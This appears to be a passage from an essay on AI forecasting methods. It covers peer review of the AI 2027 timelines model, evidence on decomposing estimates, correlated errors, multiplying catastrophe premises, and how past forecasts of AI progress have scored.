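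Journal peer review is badly suited to finding which assumption drives a result. Silberzahn and colleagues note that reviewers rarely base their comments on work with the data and often take the method of analysis for granted. Someone who only read the AI 2027 write-up would probably have missed the faulty speed-up. Peer review does have an editor who chooses the reviewers, so authors can't pick their friends or ignore an awkward objection.

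Journal review is also slow. The journal that published *Many Analysts, One Data Set* took four months to accept it, and more than nine to accept *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis. If a journal had spent nine months reviewing the AI 2027 forecast, starting in April 2025, the AI Futures Project would have replaced the model before the review ended.

Agreement after a review also doesn't show that the reviewers found the truth. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written comments from AI reviewers barely changed the spread of answers. The spread shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because the agents copied those reports.

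For AI forecasts, publishing the code and offering a bounty for errors seems the best value, provided that someone other than the forecasters awards the money. Having reviewers put numbers on the premises is a better way to examine the guesses that running the code cannot check.

### Sorting the objections that remain

Before listing what is left, a critic should ask whether the model drives the forecasters' own beliefs. Lifland said on AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project, when changing the dates in the scenario would have been a lot of work. They influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly explained the group's reasoning. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began. As Lifland remembers it, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long projects, and mainly needed training on those. A critic could move the program's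 date by two years without addressing that argument. But Lifland has also said the model was a significant part of why Kokotajlo later moved his median to 2028.

The remaining objections often contain several kinds of disagreement, and a reader can accept one part without the rest. For example, *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, praises his technical findings but calls him far too confident in his philosophical conclusions about using such forecasts. The template below splits three of his objections into an error, a definition, an empirical question and a standard.

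| Objection | Error | Definition | Empirical question | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The research speed-up is wrong for 2022. | The program left out a subtraction. Fixing it moves the median by nine months. | None | How much had AI sped up research by 2025? | Must forecasters run a backcast before they publish? |
| The time horizon shouldn't become infinite. | None. Both sides accept the algebra. | Is a task's length the time people take or the number of steps? | Does a very capable AI's success rate stay above 80% as tasks get longer? | May a forecaster use a curve that breaks down after a few years? |
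| Eleven data points can't support six or more parameters. | None | Do numbers that the forecasters guessed count as parameters fitted to the data? | Do simpler models forecast better? | How far may the date move before the model is unfit for its purpose? |

The first objection was initially misclassified as a dispute about judgement. The group discovered the mistake when it compared the code with what Lifland had meant it to do. When two sides seem stuck on a question of standards, it is worth checking the code again before they agree to differ.

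## Does taking a disagreement apart make forecasts more accurate?

Taking a disagreement apart can make forecasts more accurate, help the two sides understand each other, or bring them to agree, but it doesn't always do all three. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked people how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. The correct answer was 24.1 million. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. Another group estimated several components and combined them, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million. The direct guessers agreed with each other more but were much further from the correct answer.

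Research on disagreements about AI has mostly measured understanding or agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, which measured both, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments but hardly converged. Karger and colleagues' survey helped people understand where economists disagree, but it wasn't meant to resolve those disagreements. Most of the double crux successes that CFAR's supporters reported were conversations people had found helpful. None of this shows whose forecasts were better. The evidence on accuracy comes from older experiments on breaking estimates into parts and from the scores of past AI forecasts.

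### When estimating the parts helps

MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them either to guess quantities directly or to estimate the parts of each quantity and multiply them. The table gives the typical error for all ten quantities as a ratio, so 2 means people were off by a factor of two in either direction.

| Quantity | Direct guess | Estimate from parts |
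|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
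| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six answers have at least seven digits, and MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted that breaking up the estimate would help with numbers that are both huge and unfamiliar. It helped with five of the six. They report a roughly 20-fold improvement, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large. By the same calculation, estimating the parts made the typical error about one and a half times as large for the four smaller numbers.

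The estimate of Argentine immigrants went wrong because people disagreed about each part as widely as about the total. Breaking up the question replaced one hard question with several. Even for the population of the United States, which was one of the parts, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of almost two.

When MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies, they found the same pattern. Estimating the parts improved accuracy for all nine huge, uncertain quantities but made no overall difference for the other six. Later reviews make more modest claims. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016) lists 17 comparisons and reports that error fell by 35% in the nine that measured the reduction. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* is more sceptical. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends the method only when people can estimate the parts more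 accurately or confidently than the whole.

Breaking up the estimates also made people slightly less overconfident. Those who estimated the parts expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the true value, but 9% were. Those who guessed directly expected 39%, but 11% were. So estimating the parts prevented some enormous mistakes but didn't produce more answers that were nearly right.

These results are only a rough guide to AI forecasting, because the researchers could look up the answers, while a timelines model combines guesses about things nobody knows yet. Such a model may still help with a time horizon a thousand times longer than today's, which few people can picture, if they have a better idea of how long one doubling takes. There is less reason to expect it to help with a date, because most people's direct guesses already fall within a few decades of each other. MacGregor and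 Armstrong suggest that tiny probabilities, such as one in 100 million, could also count as extreme numbers, but they didn't test any.

### Errors in the same direction

Estimating the parts works best when the errors partly cancel out. Suppose people who guess a quantity directly are typically wrong by a factor of about 4.5, which is an error of 1.5 on a natural logarithmic scale. They then split it into three parts and multiply their estimates. Each part has a log error of 0.6, a factor of about 1.8. If *n* parts have the same log error *σ*, and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the log error of the product is

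$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\rho}$$

With independent errors, the combined error is 0.6 × √3, or 1.04, a factor of about 2.8, which is clearly better than guessing directly. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.74, a factor of about 5.7, which is worse than guessing directly. In this example, breaking up the estimate stops helping once the correlation passes about 0.54. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* makes a similar comparison for probabilities, working out how random errors in the parts affect the result.

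If one person chooses all the inputs to an AI forecast, the errors in those inputs are probably correlated. Someone who overestimates the pace of progress may enter too short a doubling time, too low a required horizon and too large a research speed-up, each of which makes the forecast date earlier. A model with a dozen inputs can therefore contain far fewer independent judgements.

The same problem applies when several methods give similar dates, as coding uplift, time horizons and revenue did for Kokotajlo in August 2026. He took the sensible precaution of guessing the inputs without working out the results, but his sense of how close AI was could still have influenced every guess. Lifland and colleagues disclose that Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. Asking different people to choose different inputs, without seeing each other's,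 would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't remove errors that everyone shares, such as a fault in METR's measurements.

### Does multiplying premises make a danger look too unlikely?

Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument for an AI catastrophe shows how quickly probabilities shrink when multiplied. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the first four premises each have a probability between 40% and 80%, but their product is about 14%.

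Critics object that anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into enough premises. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while six at 80% give 26%, so a forecaster who rates each premise ten percentage points too low halves the conclusion's probability. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* cites three critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Gwern, who think the method reliably gives probabilities that are too low.

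One way this can happen is that people forget to assume that the earlier premises are true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress stays fast. If it does, each of six premises is 95% likely, and if it doesn't, each is 50% likely. Considered separately, each premise has a probability of 72.5%, and multiplying six of those gives 15%. But the premises tend to be true together. The correct answer is

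$$0.5\times0.95^6+0.5\times0.5^6\approx 38\%$$

A forecaster who has already assumed the first three premises should be fairly sure that progress is fast, and should give the last three much more than 72.5%.

A list of premises can also leave out other ways for the event to happen. If one route has a 26% chance of leading to catastrophe and a separate, independent route has a 10% chance, the total chance is about 33%.

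Defenders can reply that the multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises and the forecaster adds up all the routes to the outcome. They can also point out that the bias doesn't always favour sceptics. A participant in the 2023 project noticed that listing everything that has to go right for humanity to survive makes survival look unlikely. The objection is a good reason to check a long multiplication, but not to prefer an unexplained guess, which may leave out the same routes without anyone noticing.

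A forecaster can check a breakdown by also guessing the answer directly or by dividing the problem differently. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends using several breakdowns and combining the results. But MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people who got two different answers tended to settle between them. If one answer is 15% because of a mistake and the other is 38%, the forecaster should find the mistake instead of choosing 26%.

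### Conditional trees and AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has also developed conditional trees, which divide a forecast into branches. An expert names an event that would change their forecast, gives a forecast for each outcome, then looks for the next such event on each branch. For example, Mara gives a dangerous AI by 2029 a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI will first complete a long research project alone. Her forecast would be 24% if that happened and 4% if it didn't, which gives a weighted average of 10% (0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4%). On the branch where the AI completes the project, she might then ask whether companies will agree to slow down.

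A tree like this helps Joel understand Mara and shows them which events to watch. But the value of information, the usual measure of a good question, doesn't measure accuracy. Scoring a tree is also slow, because only the branches whose conditions occur can be scored. If no AI completes the project alone, nobody will learn whether 24% was a good forecast.

AI forecasters could make such research much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that it is still unknown whether they can make good conditional forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

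These contests compare whole systems, so they can't show whether breaking questions into parts helped. To find out, researchers would have to give one AI the same questions with and without an instruction to estimate the parts first. They should also vary how many answers they combine, since more isn't always better. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse against the professionals than the best ten did.

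### Most people expected AI to progress more slowly

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions. The outcomes of 38 questions are now known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities that superforecasters and experts gave to AI achievements that later happened.

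| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the four probabilities for each group suggests that the results favour the experts by about 65 to one. But this treats the questions as independent, and underestimating how fast language models would improve could explain all four misses.

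Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Expecting slow change made forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

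Later forecasts of AI were often too low as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

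Todd identifies two of his own mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure that would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. After he corrected both mistakes in late 2025, his forecasts improved.

Todd thinks company leaders did well by comparison and were only slightly too optimistic. But the forecasts he compares aren't a random sample. Many of them concern benchmarks and revenue, where AI did especially well. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on the economy or employment.

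The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is only about 1.4 doublings above the May result. AI would reach it in about six months at 4.5 months per doubling, or in about ten at the old pace of seven months per doubling. The experts' date therefore allows for a large slowdown. They may have had good reasons to expect one, but there was little sign of it in the two years before the survey.

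The same panel expected artificial general intelligence much later. Assuming it arrives this century, the median dates were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition requires an AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's low forecast for time horizons is only weak evidence that these dates are too late, because an AI could be excellent at software tasks and still fall short in other occupations.

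### How two scenarios have done

Kokotajlo's forecasts were less often too slow. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and reviewed it with Collier (2026) in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He correctly predicted that AI companies would earn large revenues by 2023, that progress would depend less on bigger models and more on letting them work for longer, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He also predicted American controls on chip exports to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

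He was wrong about several other things. He expected far more AI propaganda than there was, and thought political groups would split into separate parts of the internet with their own technology. He overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories. He thought AI agents would learn by playing games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them mainly on tasks like programming and mathematics.

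This is an impressive record for a scenario written in 2021, but it's hard to score. Most of its predictions had no probabilities attached, and Kokotajlo says some weren't precise enough to judge. He also thinks he was lucky to get some of the years exactly right. And people are more likely to review a scenario that turned out well than an equally detailed one that failed.

A detailed scenario also shouldn't get a low score just because parts of it are wrong. If 20 independent predictions each have a 70% chance of being right, 14 should come true on average, but the chance of all 20 coming true is less than one in a thousand. Kokotajlo recommends using scenarios alongside ordinary forecasts. Writing events down in order can make an unlikely future seem plausible or expose a gap in a plausible one. It also gives people who disagree something concrete to compare.

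AI 2027 is easier to score because it contains more numbers. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025, they estimated the pace of progress on each measure relative to the predicted pace. At 75% of the predicted pace, a result predicted to take 12 months takes 16.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model that matches the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph on the website.

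The overall grade depends on how one combines these results. Lifland and Kokotajlo first got about 65% by averaging the predictions by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, after removing some old predictions and adding newer data. They also listed mistakes about China, which hadn't merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and about how secure the leading American companies would be.

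The forecasters graded their own work, but they published their predictions and results, so others can check the grades. Todd also counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts he compared. But doing well in 2025 and early 2026 doesn't test the scenario's most disputed claim, that AI research would accelerate enormously during 2027.

### Do the scores favour one way of forecasting?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

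This counts in favour of simple trends, as titotal would expect. But the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks are different, and assuming that AI wouldn't improve would have produced terrible forecasts of them.

Forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which one. In early 2025 they could have used the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 or the faster one since 2024. The faster trend turned out to be more accurate, but they couldn't have known that just from deciding to extend a trend. Forecasters who use historical base rates have the same problem, because they first have to decide which past technologies resemble AI.

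Explicit models have a mixed record. The corrections to the AI 2027 timelines model moved its date later, but its successor then predicted too little acceleration. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimate for Anthropic implies this much acceleration.

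They responded by comparing the model with several simple extrapolations. Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. When the group kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. These dates span more than a year, and nobody can check their accuracy yet. Most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either could affect several of the results.

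A long list of scored AI questions can contain much less evidence than it seems to. If the errors of *n* forecasts all correlate with each other at *ρ*, the forecasts provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasts. Fast progress since 2024 made nearly everyone who expected it look skilful on many questions at once, whether they had good reasons or were just optimistic.

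So far, the scores support combining several people's forecasts and giving recent trends more weight than many forecasters did. They don't show whether complicated models forecast better than simple ones. For a fair comparison, people would need to register a simple forecast and a model's forecast of the same events in advance, on questions that don't all depend on the overall pace of AI.

### Why good scores don't settle distant forecasts

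The tournament also tested whether people who forecast well over three years have a particular view of the next 75. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and views of long-term risks, so nobody can currently use those scores to choose between a low forecast of extinction and a high one. This doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant, since the number of questions was small and the groups' scores were close together.

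The participants' conditional forecasts show part of the reason. The superforecasters who took a survey after the tournament had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and the experts had put it at 2%. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, their forecasts of human extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and 6%. The experts' forecast was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, though the survey also defined extinction less precisely. Even if rapid AI progress convinced every superforecaster that the experts were right about timing, most of the disagreement would remain.

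The remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond. Predicting test scores gives forecasters little practice at judging either. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to see what the members of its current panel who are most accurate on questions such as coding benchmarks believe about other topics. This will be more useful for questions about economic effects in 2030 than for questions about extinction, because the economic forecasts will also be scored.

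For questions beyond 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. But superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. Their scores may reflect how well they know their colleagues rather than their ability to foresee the future.

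### A test that nobody seems to have run

No study appears to have tested whether separating factual from evaluative cruxes makes AI forecasts more accurate. The experiments on estimating parts of a question come closest, but all of those parts were factual.

Separating factual from evaluative disagreements may make some forecasts more accurate. In the earlier example, Mara could have published 16% instead of 25% if she had noticed that her fear of underestimating the danger was a value judgement. But forecasters who already keep value judgements out of their estimates would gain nothing, and sorting cruxes can't correct a false belief.

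A researcher could randomly assign pairs of people who disagree either to discuss a set of questions freely or to sort their cruxes first, giving both groups the same amount of time. To measure the three benefits separately, the researcher would score the forecasts against what happened, ask each person to summarise the other's view, and record how far apart each pair's forecasts were at the end.

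The effect on accuracy would be hard to detect. Suppose people in Mara's position forecast 25% for events that happen 16% of the time. Their average Brier score would be only (0.25 − 0.16)², or 0.0081, worse than if they had forecast 16%, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.066. Researchers would need roughly 270 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, and the 2022 tournament has resolved 38. AI forecasters could easily answer that many questions, but researchers would still have to check whether a method that helps an AI also helps people who care about the outcome.
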